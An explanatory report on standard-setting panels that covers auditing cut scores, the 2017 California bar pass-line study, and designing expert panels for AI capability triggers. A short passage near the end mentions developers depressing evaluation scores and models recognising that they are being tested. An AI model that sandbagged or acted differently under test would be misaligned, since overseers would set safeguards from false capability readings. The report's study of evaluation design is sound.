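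Before anyone calculates the final cut score, a reviewer who has not seen the ratings reads each panelist's answers to the questions about the task. If the answers show that a panelist rated the wrong kind of test taker or misread the scale, that panelist's ratings are excluded. Panelists are never excluded for low confidence or for disagreeing with the result. The organisers report the cut score with and without the excluded ratings. If more than three of the fifteen panelists are excluded, the organisers make no recommendation and repeat the study.

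Without the ban on excluding people for low confidence, the organisers could produce a unanimous panel by removing everyone who disagreed. Because of the ban, panelists should also answer the questions at different times: those about the task when they hand in their final ratings, and the one about confidence after they have seen the cut score.

Under this rule, the recommendation in the example is 68.0, and the board also sees 66.0. If the plan had no rule, the organisers should keep 66.0, because it is the result of the agreed calculation, and report 68.0 beside it with the reason for the difference.

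Excluding the three also assumes that they would have agreed with the others if they had understood, which may not be true. If the organisers had asked the same question after the first round, they could have explained the task again and let the three re-rate the items. If their average had then risen to 62, the cut score would have been 66.8. The remaining gap of six points would have been a real difference of opinion, which exclusion would have hidden.

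### How much approval is worth

Most panelists give favourable answers, and there are reasons for this besides a good study. They may not want to criticise people who have looked after them for two days. They have also put a lot of work into the result and would like to think it was worthwhile. And most have taken part in only one such meeting, so they can't compare it with a better one.

An unfavourable answer goes against these pressures, so it is more informative. To see by how much, suppose that 80% of panelists understand the task. Of those who do, 95% tick "clear", and of those who don't, 70% tick it anyway. The chance that someone who ticks "clear" has understood is

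$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.70} \approx 0.84$$

That is barely higher than the 80% we began with. The chance that someone who ticks "not clear" has misunderstood is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.05} = 0.60$$

which is three times the original 20%. These percentages are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever many confused people give favourable answers and few others complain.

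Panelists' complaints need checking, because someone who lost an argument may call the discussion unfair, and a teacher whose students will take the test may object to any high cut score. If a panelist says they had no chance to speak, for example, the organisers can check the speaking times in the observer's log.

Panelists' confidence can grow without any change in the cut score. Rodeck and colleagues asked panelists to rate their confidence in each of three rounds on a four-point scale. The average rose from 2.75 to 3.65 in the English-speaking group and from 2.74 to 3.74 in the French-speaking group, but the average cut scores didn't change significantly. The spread of cut scores narrowed in the second round and stayed about the same in the third, while confidence rose in both. Panelists were probably getting used to an unfamiliar task. But they rated all three rounds at the end, so they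 may also have misremembered how they felt in the first.

Pitoniak's study is a better test of the value of panelists' approval, because nearly all the panelists had used both methods and could compare them. There are several ways to calculate an Item Cluster cut score, and the table uses the one Pitoniak thought most attractive.

| | Direct Consensus | Item Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Morning cut score | 34 of 46 items | 28.2 of 46 items |
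| Afternoon cut score | 30 of 45 items | 26.5 of 45 items |
| Estimated pass rates, morning and afternoon | 27% and 35% | 49% and 49% |
| Thought the cut score would definitely or probably be in the right place | 13 of 15 | 7 of 16 |
| Would recommend only this method | 11 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Panelists clearly preferred Direct Consensus, the method with the less consistent results. The afternoon test was slightly harder, but even after allowing for this, the estimated pass rates differ by eight percentage points. Among the roughly 40,000 candidates Pitoniak assumes, that difference would be about 3,200 people.

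Neither panel could judge from its own discussion whether the other would arrive at the same cut score. The panelists also had good reasons to like Direct Consensus. It took about two hours, compared with three and a half to four for Item Cluster, and they had debated and agreed on its cut score, whereas the analyst calculated the Item Cluster scores after they had gone home. Seven of the 15 reported very high confidence in the Direct Consensus result, compared with one of the 16 for Item Cluster. The two questions weren't quite equivalent, because the Item Cluster question asked about the ratings, not a cut score that panelists had seen.

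Approval also differed between the panels. Five of the seven respondents who had started with Item Cluster thought only Direct Consensus would produce a defensible passing score. Only two of the eight who had started with Direct Consensus agreed, and the other six had confidence in both methods. The order of the methods may explain the difference, but the panels themselves may also have differed.

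One study with 16 accountants can't establish that approval is worthless. The Direct Consensus pass rates were closer to the examination's usual 24% to 28%, so the panelists may have put the cut score in the right place. But a board could not have predicted from their approval that another panel would set a noticeably different one. A board that had convened only the morning panel would have seen a unanimous cut score of 34, which seven of the eight panelists thought was probably in the right place, and might never have learned about the supposed 75% rule.

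The most useful survey answers were unfavourable to the Item Cluster method, which shows panelists which wrong options a candidate chose so that they can judge the whole pattern of answers and not just the number correct. When asked what had influenced them, only seven of the 16 panelists circled the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their ratings were consistent with this, having an average correlation of 0.95 with the number of items each candidate got right. Pitoniak concluded that if most panelists don't use the pattern of answers, the method's practical value is open to question.

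## Documenting the study so that others can audit it

A study's technical report and supporting files should let an outsider retrace how the cut score was set, from the first invitation through the policy body's vote. Most of the checks described so far depend on these records. For example, readers can question the Item Cluster method because Pitoniak published the panelists' survey answers as well as their ratings.

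### What to keep

The table lists claims that the organisers of the water-treatment study might make in their report, and the record and check each claim needs. In this version, the panel recommends a cut score of 66 and the licensing board adopts 64.

| Claim | Record | Check |
|---|---|---|
| We fixed the method and combining rule in advance | Dated plan, reviewers' comments, every revision | Compare the date of the last revision with the time of the first rating |
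| The panel met its targets | Invitations, refusals, attendance | Recount each group |
| The panelists were qualified | Job, experience and declared interests, by code number | Test each entry against the eligibility rule |
| All panelists had the same training | Script, slides, performance level description, observer's log | Look for places where the log departs from the script |
| First ratings were independent | Every item rating, by panelist and round, with times | Look for first-round ratings entered after discussion began |
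| The feedback was accurate | The exact files that panelists saw | Rework a few figures by hand |
| Panelists understood the task | Readiness answers and both surveys, by code number | Compare wrong answers with those panelists' ratings |
| We followed the plan | Log of deviations, with reasons and who had seen the ratings | Look for differences that nobody logged |
| The ratings give 66 | Spreadsheet or code, exclusions, rounding rule | Recalculate from the ratings |
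| The panel recommended 66 | Signed statement, standard error, any dissent | Compare it with the calculated figure |
| The board had good reasons for 64 | Minutes, votes, written reasons, the evidence it saw | Ask whether the reasons support 64 in particular |

A columnist in The Bar Examiner proposes that anyone who doubts the process should be able to look at the panelists' credentials and conclude that they were right for the job. An entry that reads only "Senior operator, 14 years" won't persuade a sceptic who wants to know whether the panelist supervises beginners.

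The record of invitations matters for the same reason. In a 2025 petition about a later bar examination, the State Bar of California admitted that staff looking for attorneys to review questions had not advertised widely because they feared having to turn people away. Balassone (2025) reports that the California Supreme Court tightened the eligibility rules that December for several kinds of expert, including the panelists who set scores.

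The file should also record corrections. The same petition notes that an earlier presentation gave the wrong number of people who answered every scored multiple-choice question: 3,733 instead of 3,503. Anyone who relied on the first figure can then see why it differs from the one in the petition.

Records are much easier to collect during the study than afterwards. The U.S. Department of Education's *Preparing for Peer Review* (2023), a set of conference slides, advises states to keep a table of what reviewers require, the evidence the state expects to have and its current status, and to update it as they work. Someone who notices a gap in the table can then save the missing file while it still exists. The Oregon State Bar's *Materials (SSTF)* is a simple model for the public part of the record. The task force that reviewed Oregon's pass mark put its roster, minutes, background documents,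 public comments and final report on one website.

### Recomputing, checking and judging

Auditing a study can mean recomputing the cut score, checking that the organisers followed their plan, or judging whether the plan was sound. A study can pass one of these audits and fail another.

The five panelists' cut scores had a mean of 64 and a median of 61. Anyone with the ratings can confirm that a reported cut score of 64 is the mean, but only someone who has read the plan will notice if the plan called for the median. The median may itself have been a poor choice, for example if one group had an unplanned majority on the panel.

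Recomputing the cut score can take an afternoon and requires only the ratings and the rule for combining them. Checking whether the study followed its plan takes longer, because the auditor has to compare the plan with the scripts, logs and attendance lists. If the plan is vague, there is little to check. Judging whether the procedure was sound requires someone who knows the research on the method, and two such people can reasonably disagree.

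Auditors should state in their letter which of the three they did, because someone who only reran the spreadsheet could also write "We reviewed the study and confirmed its results."

### Who does the auditing

State testing programmes often ask their technical advisory committee to review a study first. The committee knows the programme and can review both the plan and the technical report. When it reviews the report, however, it is partly checking its own advice, so an important study also needs reviewers who did not help plan it.

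The federal government reviews evidence about state school tests. According to WestEd's *Guidance for Supporting Assessment Peer Review Submissions* (2025), every state must submit evidence to the US Department of Education that its federally required tests meet a list of "critical elements". Education Week (2014) reported that, at the time, three experts in measurement or large-scale testing judged each state's evidence on 39 elements. The Center for Assessment's *Annotated Peer Review Guidance* (2015) lists setting achievement standards as element 6.2.

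Afterwards, the Department writes to the state. Its letter to Georgia about two English-proficiency tests, for example, has a table listing the unmet elements beside the evidence the Department requested. A test that passes may need more evidence later, because the requirements change. The U.S. Department of Education (2020) told Colorado that an alternate test that had met every requirement in the previous review now needed evidence for a new one.

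Peer reviewers have a whole testing system to cover, so they probably won't recalculate a cut score from individual ratings. They can more easily notice when a state has no record of how it chose its panel.

Certification programmes can seek accreditation from bodies such as the NCCA, which requires numerical targets for the panel. An accreditor has more leverage than an adviser because it can withhold accreditation from a programme that never set any targets. Public auditors sometimes review examinations too. The California State Auditor examined the February 2025 bar examination and found flaws in how the State Bar had checked its new questions. That audit did not cover the cut score, but a similar office could examine one.

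An organisation can also hire reviewers for a single study, as California did in 2017.

### The California bar examination study

In February 2017 the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar for a "thorough and expedited study" of the bar examination's pass rate. According to the State Bar's *California Bar Examination Studies Fact Sheet*, the pass line of 1440 was more than three decades old, and critics objected that only Delaware's was higher.

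Most of what follows comes from the State Bar of California's *Report to the Admissions and Education Committee* (2017), in which staff responded to public comments on the study. Chad Buckendahl, a testing specialist at the consultancy ACS Ventures, ran the study. The State Bar also hired Mary Pitoniak, who drew up the five procedural criteria, and Tracy Montez, of the state's Department of Consumer Affairs, to observe and review his work.

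The court chose 20 panelists from almost 40 nominees. Staff described them as varied in practice area, experience, demographics and location. Two were educators, although Montez advised that educators generally shouldn't serve. The fact sheet describes the panel as 20 practising attorneys. Both descriptions may be right, since a law teacher can also practise, but an auditor would want the roster to check. An auditor would also want the court's selection criteria, because the court picked its own advisers and would make the final decision.

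The panel met for two and a half days and used a modified version of the Analytic Judgment Method, in which panelists sort real answers instead of rating items. They discussed the performance level description and practised on ten papers. Each panelist then sorted 30 answers to each of four questions as below, meeting or exceeding minimum competence, and picked the two best answers that fell below it and the two weakest that met it.

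The analyst looked up the marks that bar graders had given to these borderline answers and took the midpoint between the two groups as the panelist's cut score. Since the panel had judged only written work, Buckendahl had to convert the result to the scale for the whole examination. The converted score was 1439, almost exactly the existing pass line.

### What the reviewers and critics found

Pitoniak thought the panel could have spent more time defining minimum competence. She also noted that one panelist with long experience grading the examination seemed to have outsized influence. But she found "no fatal flaws" and called the recommended score credible information for the court's decision.

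State Bar staff later interviewed 15 of the 20 panelists about the influential one. All but two had noticed that he was more vocal, and they commonly said he hadn't swayed them. This is weak evidence, because people often don't know what has influenced them and the interviewers worked for the organisation that commissioned the study. Comparing ratings from before and after he spoke would have been more informative.

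The organisers had also dropped their plan to give panelists a separate marking guide for each question. They used one general guide instead, after law school deans argued that specific ones would bias the panel. The State Bar disclosed the change and its reason, and staff called it "a preference rather than a flaw". But without a shared account of what a competent answer to each question contains, panelists may have been looking for different things.

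Merritt (2017), a law professor at Ohio State University, argued in a letter to the court that this kind of disagreement ran through the results. Thirteen times, a panelist chose an essay as borderline when graders had given it 80 or 85 marks, though the typical borderline essay had about 60. On one question, eight of the ten panelists in her chart called a lower-scoring essay competent and a higher-scoring one incompetent. She attributes this to inconsistency among the panelists, but it could equally come from the graders, since a panelist may have been right about an essay that was marked generously.

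The 20 panelists' cut scores for the written part ranged from 380 to 460. Benjamin Nyblade of UCLA's law school, who raised the same objection, called them "all over the map". Staff replied that he and Merritt should have looked instead at all 320 borderline choices, which cluster around a mark of 61. But the same 20 people made those choices, 16 each, so the choices can't show that the panelists agreed more than their final scores suggest. Merritt accepts that repeating the study might give a similar median, but objects that the median of widely scattered scores needn't represent any shared idea of competence.

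The two sides also produced different cut scores for the written part from the same judgments:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 panelists' cut scores | 428 | 425 |
| The 320 borderline marks, multiplied by 7 | 427 | 420 |

The multiplier is 7 because there were five essays and a performance test that counted double. Staff compared the two means and took the result as confirmation, while Merritt compared the medians and found a five-point discrepancy. Both calculations are correct, so a plan has to specify what the analyst will average and how.

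Merritt's most technical criticism concerns the conversion to the full scale. Buckendahl used equipercentile linking, which finds the total score that the same percentage of candidates reach as reach the written cut score. This works best if people who do well on one part also do well on the other. In support, he cited a correlation of 0.97 between written scores and total scores. But the written part made up 65% of the total at the time, so the two were bound to be closely related. If written and multiple-choice scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, the correlation between the written score and the total is

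$$\frac{0.65 + 0.35r}{\sqrt{0.65^2 + 0.35^2 + 2(0.65)(0.35)r}}$$

This formula gives 0.88 even when the two parts are uncorrelated (r = 0). Merritt reports correlations between them of 0.55 to 0.73, and putting 0.73 into the formula gives 0.97. The 0.97 therefore adds no information beyond the 0.73 correlation.

She was right about the correlation, but it may not have moved the cut score much. At a cut score of 1440, about 43% of candidates passed in 2016, so the pass line was near the 57th percentile. If scores roughly follow a normal curve and r is 0.55, people at the 57th percentile in writing would average about the 54th on the multiple-choice part. If the pass line had been at the 90th percentile, people on it would have averaged about the 76th, and the choice of linking method would have mattered far more.

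### From 1439 to 1390

The State Bar of California released the study in August 2017 and, in *2017 Standard Setting Study and Related Options* (2017), invited comments on the study's methodology and on two possible pass lines, 1440 and 1414. Its *Public Minutes* (2017) for the meeting that approved this step list the motion and the attendees, but no vote count or reasons. Readers need *State Bar of California* (2017), an article in the California Regulatory Law Reporter, to learn that four committee members objected because other studies were still under way.

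The same article explains that 1414 was one standard error below the study's median of 1439. The standard error was therefore 25 points. At the end of August, staff added a third option, 1390, which is just inside two standard errors:

$$1439 - 2 \times 25 = 1389$$

The standard error can show that the study doesn't rule out 1390, but not that 1390 is better than 1439, because 1488 is as far above 1439 as 1390 is below it. Staff acknowledged that a higher score would deserve similar confidence, but didn't offer one. A columnist for Courthouse News (2017) complained that they had ignored this possibility.

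The evidence about the panel supports the cut score the panel recommended. If a policy board chooses a different score, readers can use that evidence to see how far the board has moved, but the board has to give its own reasons for raising or lowering the score.

State Bar staff gave three reasons for considering 1390: people had asked for it in public comments, it was within the study's margin of error, and it might improve diversity and access to legal services. Being within the margin of error makes 1390 permissible but isn't a reason to choose it. The comments are also poor evidence of opinion. Staff warned that they weren't a representative sample and that nothing prevented duplicates. Early comments favoured a lower score by three to one, but after the State Bar sent a survey to every licensed attorney in California, 53% of the final total favoured no change.

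The third is a proper policy reason, and the staff report has enough data to test it. Staff simulated pass rates for two past examinations:

| | 2008 at 1440 | 2008 at 1390 | 2016 at 1440 | 2016 at 1390 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 61.9% | 69.9% | 43.3% | 52.1% |
| White candidates | 68.0% | 75.5% | 51.2% | 60.1% |
| Black candidates | 34.5% | 45.3% | 20.6% | 28.9% |

Staff wrote that the lower score, 1390, would have significantly reduced the disparity between white and black candidates in 2016. The disparity would have shrunk in relative terms, from a white pass rate 149% higher than the black rate to one 108% higher, but the gap in percentage points would have grown slightly, from 30.6 to 31.2. For 2008, staff gave the gap at 1390 as 27.9 points, but the pass rates in their own table differ by 30.2. Neither point defeats the case for 1390, since more black candidates would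 have passed in both years. But a board that relied on a smaller gap would need to say whether it meant the relative gap or the gap in percentage points.

The Committee of Bar Examiners voted 13 to 1 to leave the pass line unchanged until the other studies were finished. The Board of Trustees then voted 6 to 5 to send the court all three options. In October 2017 the court kept the pass line at 1440. According to ABA Journal's *Cut score for California state bar exam to stay at 1440* (2017), the justices wrote that they were "not persuaded" by the information available at the time.

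In July 2020 the court permanently lowered the pass line to 1390. The Los Angeles Times' *California sets remote bar exam for October, lowers passing score* (2020) quotes the court's letter on the pandemic's "unprecedented impact on professional licensure testing", and ABA Journal's *California announces online October bar exam, lowered cut score and supervised practice* adds that the change followed "various requests and reports". A pandemic is a good reason to hold an examination online, but it doesn't change how much a new lawyer has to know, so a permanently lower pass line needs a reason that will still apply when the pandemic is over.

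The court said more about the number four years later, when a law school dean asked it to go lower. In *Request to lower the California Bar Exam's minimum passing score* (California Supreme Court, 2024), the court's clerk explained that 1390 was already "at the very bottom of the range" that the 2017 study had identified. The clerk also answered each of the dean's arguments, replying, for example, that other states' pass lines may not be comparable and that a low number of disciplinary cases doesn't prove lawyers are competent, because much poor work never leads to discipline. This is closer to what an auditor needs, but it mainly explains why the court wouldn't go below 1390, not why it had lowered the score from 1440.

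*Section 6046.8* of the California Business and Professions Code (2017) required the State Bar's trustees to evaluate the examination at least every seven years and to make a decision on the passing score that was "supported by findings". A newer version has since replaced it.

The State Bar changed a recommended score again after the February 2025 examination, when many candidates' software froze or crashed. Its committee recommended a raw passing score of 534, which was 26 points, or two standard errors of measurement, below the 560 that Buckendahl, the psychometrician, had recommended (State Bar of California, 2025). The committee cited candidates' experiences, their performance, and the difficulty of working out how badly each person had been disrupted.

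Those are real reasons, published with the decision, and they explain why the committee lowered the score for everyone, but not why it chose 26 points. The standard error of measurement covers only chance variation, whereas crashing software pushes scores down. The true effect could have been 10 points or 50. The committee could have described the figure as a deliberate allowance and said what it would have done if the disruption had been half as bad.

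### Privacy and test security

Some of the audit file has to stay private. Panelists may not want colleagues to know who voted for a high cut score, and the examination is no longer valid if candidates see live questions. Organisers can also use these concerns to withhold records that would merely embarrass them, so each omission needs a stated reason.

The report can label each panelist's ratings with a code number and list names and qualifications separately, in a different order. If a column such as "region" would still identify someone, the public version should merge regions or leave the column out.

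Organisers can often publish how questions performed without publishing the questions. In its 2025 petition, the State Bar listed the 29 multiple-choice questions it had removed from scoring. For each, it gave the subject, who wrote it, the percentage of candidates who chose each answer, and statistics on its difficulty and on how well it separated strong candidates from weak ones. Readers can see that 17 questions failed because weaker candidates did better on them than stronger ones, and can recount the total, without seeing the questions themselves. The State Bar redacted another exhibit to protect confidential examination data, and said so in a footnote.

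The petition also discloses what Buckendahl told the 2025 panel before it judged the multiple-choice questions: candidates who had passed recent February examinations would typically get 110 to 124 of them right. Panelists could easily have treated that range as the answer. Since the guidance is on record and contains nothing secret, an auditor can compare it with the panelists' ratings.

Other organizations may own the data an auditor needs. The National Conference of Bar Examiners doesn't publish how its multiple-choice questions perform, so the State Bar couldn't compare the new questions with them. In 2017 law schools hesitated to hand over students' records for a related study because of a federal privacy law. Eleven eventually took part, giving the researchers detailed data on more than 7,000 students.

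The usual solution is to keep two versions of the file. The public version omits only material that would identify someone or reveal a live question, and it lists what was omitted and why. An independent auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement sees the rest and publishes a statement of what they checked. Item ratings with code numbers should nearly always be in the public version. Merritt's chart of the borderline essays needed only panelist numbers and marks, not names or essay text.

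## Designing a panel procedure for an AI capability trigger

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe what they will do when a model becomes dangerously capable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but are too loose to enforce consistently. Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone beyond the tools they already had. Such a phrase is a vague performance standard that somebody still has to turn into a cut score.

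This section uses an invented suite of 40 cyber tasks as its example. A developer whose model reaches the trigger has to keep it off general release until new safeguards are working. A lower cut score is therefore stricter, unlike on a licensing test, because the developer has to act sooner. Any mistake that inflates the panelists' ratings raises the cut score and allows more dangerous models to be released without the new safeguards.

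### The steps

The policy body might be a regulator or, under a voluntary framework, a committee set up by the developer. The work would run as follows:

1. The policy body states what the developer must do at the trigger, and who will set the safety margin.
2. A standards committee writes the performance standard, and the policy body approves it.
3. Evaluation specialists fix the test conditions, including the tools a model may use, the number of attempts, the spending limit and whether to switch off its safeguards.
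4. The organisers write the plan, including the combining rule, and have outsiders review it.
5. They recruit 16 panelists, record their interests and form two half-panels with the same mix of expertise.
6. The panelists train, try some practice tasks and answer questions with known answers.
7. Each panelist privately estimates, for every task, the chance that a borderline model would solve it.
8. The panelists see how some existing models did on a sample of the tasks, with the models' names removed. They discuss the ratings they disagree on most, then rate again in private.
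9. The analyst calculates the cut score for each half-panel and for all 16 panelists.
10. The policy body chooses a safety margin and publishes the cut score, the margin and the trigger separately.
11. The organisers repeat the study by a fixed date, or sooner if the tasks or test conditions change.

Most of this procedure comes from educational testing. The main difference is that panelists see no impact data, which for a trigger would be a list of the companies whose models cross the threshold. Panelists who saw that list would know whose business their ratings could hurt. The policy body needs the list, but the panel can do its work without it.

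### A standard that panelists can use

The performance standard should name a harm, an actor and a level of help. "Gives meaningful uplift to cyber attackers" is vague about all of these. A more usable version might read:

> A five-person criminal group can run hacking tools it has bought, but can't find new security flaws. It spends three months trying to shut down the computers of a regional hospital, which installs updates promptly but has no security staff at night. With the internet and its usual tools, the group has a 5% chance of success. If it also has the model, its chance is at least 15%.

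The borderline model is one that raises the group's chance to exactly 15%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines its nine attack scenarios in a similar way, by actor, target and method of attack. The actors range from amateurs to the most capable state hackers. A single standard can't cover that range, so a policy body that also worries about state espionage would need another standard and probably other tasks.

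The details about the hospital matter because panelists will otherwise supply their own. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how much a language model would help a cybercrime group. The experts wanted to know how well defended the target was, how good the group was at using language models and how long it had. An expert who assumes the group has a weekend will give a different answer from one who assumes it has a year.

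The 5% baseline also needs a date. Jackson and colleagues warn that as criminals come to use AI routinely, it will be harder to find out how well they would do without it. Suppose that last year's models have already raised the group's chance of success to 12%. If the standard said only "triples the chance of success" instead of fixing the threshold at 15%, a new model would have to raise the chance to 36% before it counted as dangerous.

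### From ratings to a cut score

The tasks come in four tiers of ten, from exploiting a well-known flaw to combining several new ones in a realistic network. These are the panel's final ratings:

| Tier | Tasks | Mean rating | Tasks a borderline model should solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 4 (hardest) | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
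| Total | 40 | | 24.0 |

The panel therefore recommends a cut score of 24 out of 40.

The easiest mistake is for panelists to imagine a frightening model instead of a borderline one. If they picture a model that could take down almost any hospital, their mean ratings might be 1.00, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50. Summed over all the tasks, these ratings give 32.5, so a model would have to solve 33 tasks to reach the trigger, and one that solved 30 would go on general release.

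The ratings also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose the panel has in mind one attempt at each task, but the testers allow ten and count any success. On a tier 4 task, the borderline model's chance would rise from 0.15 to

$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

if the attempts were independent. Doing the same for every tier gives an expected score of about 38 instead of 24. The real increase would be smaller, because a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. But a trigger of 24 means little unless the number of attempts is part of it.

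A total score can also hide an unusual pattern of results. A model that solved 5, 5, 4 and 8 tasks in the four tiers would score only 22, despite doing very well on the hardest tasks. It might have failed easy tasks because of formatting errors that a criminal could correct by hand. The plan could add a rule that solving five tier 4 tasks also sets off the trigger. A borderline model would do that only about 1% of the time if its results on different tasks were independent.

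### The safety margin

The cut score of 24 is the panel's best estimate of how a borderline model would score, with no allowance for error. Even if the estimate is exactly right, such a model could score 22 on a bad day. If its results on the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{10(0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.15 \times 0.85)} \approx 2.4$$

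The panel's cut score may be wrong too. If the half-panels' cut scores are 22.2 and 25.8, the standard error is 1.8, and the combined uncertainty is √(2.4² + 1.8²), or 3.0 tasks.

How much to subtract depends on the costs of being wrong. If acting too late is ten times as costly as acting too early, the developer should act once the chance that the model meets the standard reaches 1 in 11, or about 9%. On a normal curve, that is 1.34 standard deviations below the cut score:

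$$\text{trigger} = 24 - 1.34 \times 3.0 \approx 20$$

| Cost of acting too late, relative to too early | Margin | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 24 |
| 10 times | 4 | 20 |
| 100 times | 7 | 17 |

This rough calculation treats all levels of capability as equally likely before the test and leaves out the time it takes to respond. If the developer needs three months to build the safeguards, and its models typically gain two tasks in that time, the policy body could reasonably lower the cut score by another two tasks.

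The policy body should choose the margin, because expertise in judging cyberattacks doesn't qualify panelists to decide how long to delay a product to make a hospital safer. Caution is also counted twice if panelists add their own. If they all lower every rating by 0.05 to be safe, the cut score falls by two before the policy body subtracts its margin.

A developer shouldn't choose the margin alone. Acting too early mostly harms the developer, while acting too late mostly harms hospitals and patients, so the developer has a reason to prefer a small margin. For a voluntary trigger, a committee with a majority of outside members could choose it instead. The committee should publish the ratio it used to weigh the two harms, which would help explain the size of the margin. The State Bar of California didn't provide that kind of explanation in 2025, when it gave reasons for lowering its passing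 score but not for lowering it by 26 points.

The ratio is hard to estimate, but some reports have tried to put figures on the harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI systems that enable an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza. If a study of the other steps in an attack also had significant results, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, and describes all such forecasts as highly uncertain.

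### What testing cannot supply

*Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) summarises Michael Kane's account of test scores. In his account, anyone who uses a score assumes at least that the scoring is fair, that the score would be about the same on another occasion, and that performance on the test carries over to the real world. The same assumptions apply to a model's score, but a trigger panel has less evidence for them.

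Analysts can work out how hard each bar examination question is from the answers of thousands of candidates. A cyber suite may have results from only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. There is also no population of candidates to count near the cut score, so the policy body can't ask how many people a four-point change would affect. It could instead ask how many months a developer's models are likely to spend between scores of 20 and 24.

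Panelists setting an AI capability trigger have few borderline models to observe, and possibly none, whereas someone who supervises new water-treatment operators can remember a few who barely coped. Knowing that a model raises a criminal group's chance of success to 15% would require an experiment, such as having teams with modest skills attack a replica of a hospital network with and without the model. Without such experiments, the panelists have to imagine both the model and its effects.

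A developer may be better off if its model scores badly, unlike licence candidates, who try to pass. It could lower the score by giving the model poor tools or stopping the test early, so the plan fixes the test conditions, and someone independent should run the tests. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried about gaming and about models recognising that they are being tested.

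A licensing board's errors partly offset each other because some weak candidates pass and some good ones fail. An AI capability trigger applies to a single model that millions of people may use, so there is no opposite error to offset a missed trigger.

### Forecasts of biological risk

The studies closest to this procedure have estimated risks rather than recommended cut scores. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes one of them, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI models reached various levels of capability.

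The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This estimate is nearly a trigger already, since it links a specific test result to a fivefold increase in risk. The experts also put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at only 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. A policy body could use such estimates to decide what a trigger should require.

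Most participants did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A policy body that used the forecasts to schedule its first test would have run it at least five years late.

In a later study, experts made the opposite mistake. A nonprofit called Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many would complete all three core tasks:

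| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Tournament forecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people out of 76 and four out of 77. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a small benefit. A rough 95% interval for the models' effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, which excludes the 15 points implied by the median forecasts.

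In these two studies, experts expected AI to take longer to do well on a test than it did, and overestimated how much it would help someone in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) shows a similar contrast with the laboratory trial, since language models enabled people with little biology training to match or beat experts on tasks done at a computer. If cyber panelists have the same misconceptions, they will think that a model that does only moderately well on the test can give serious help. Their ratings would then be too low, and the trigger would come too early. An early trigger is the less dangerous error, but it could keep a harmless model off the market. A policy body could also add a margin for caution to a cut score that was already too low. Newer models may be more useful in a laboratory than those of mid-2025, so both findings need repeating.

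The forecasters learned from the trial. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The range of estimates also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may reflect conformity.

### SaferAI's cyber panels

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the two cyber studies by Murray and colleagues. Its experts started from a test result and estimated how much a model with that result would help an attacker, which is the opposite direction from an Angoff panel's reasoning.

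The pilot used five tasks from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. The organisers told the experts that, without a language model, a cybercrime group had a 25% chance of successfully developing and deploying malware. For each task, the experts then estimated the group's chance with a model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

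Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven stayed to the end. Murray and colleagues left out the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The published table has final estimates from only five people for the third task.

The experts worked in two groups. The mean final estimates for the first three tasks, calculated from the published table, are:

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
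|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |

If the performance standard had been a 40% chance of success, Group A would have put the trigger at the 42-minute task and Group B somewhere beyond the 123-minute one. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. An average of the two groups wouldn't represent either view. More realistic tasks and experiments on how much models help real teams would be useful.

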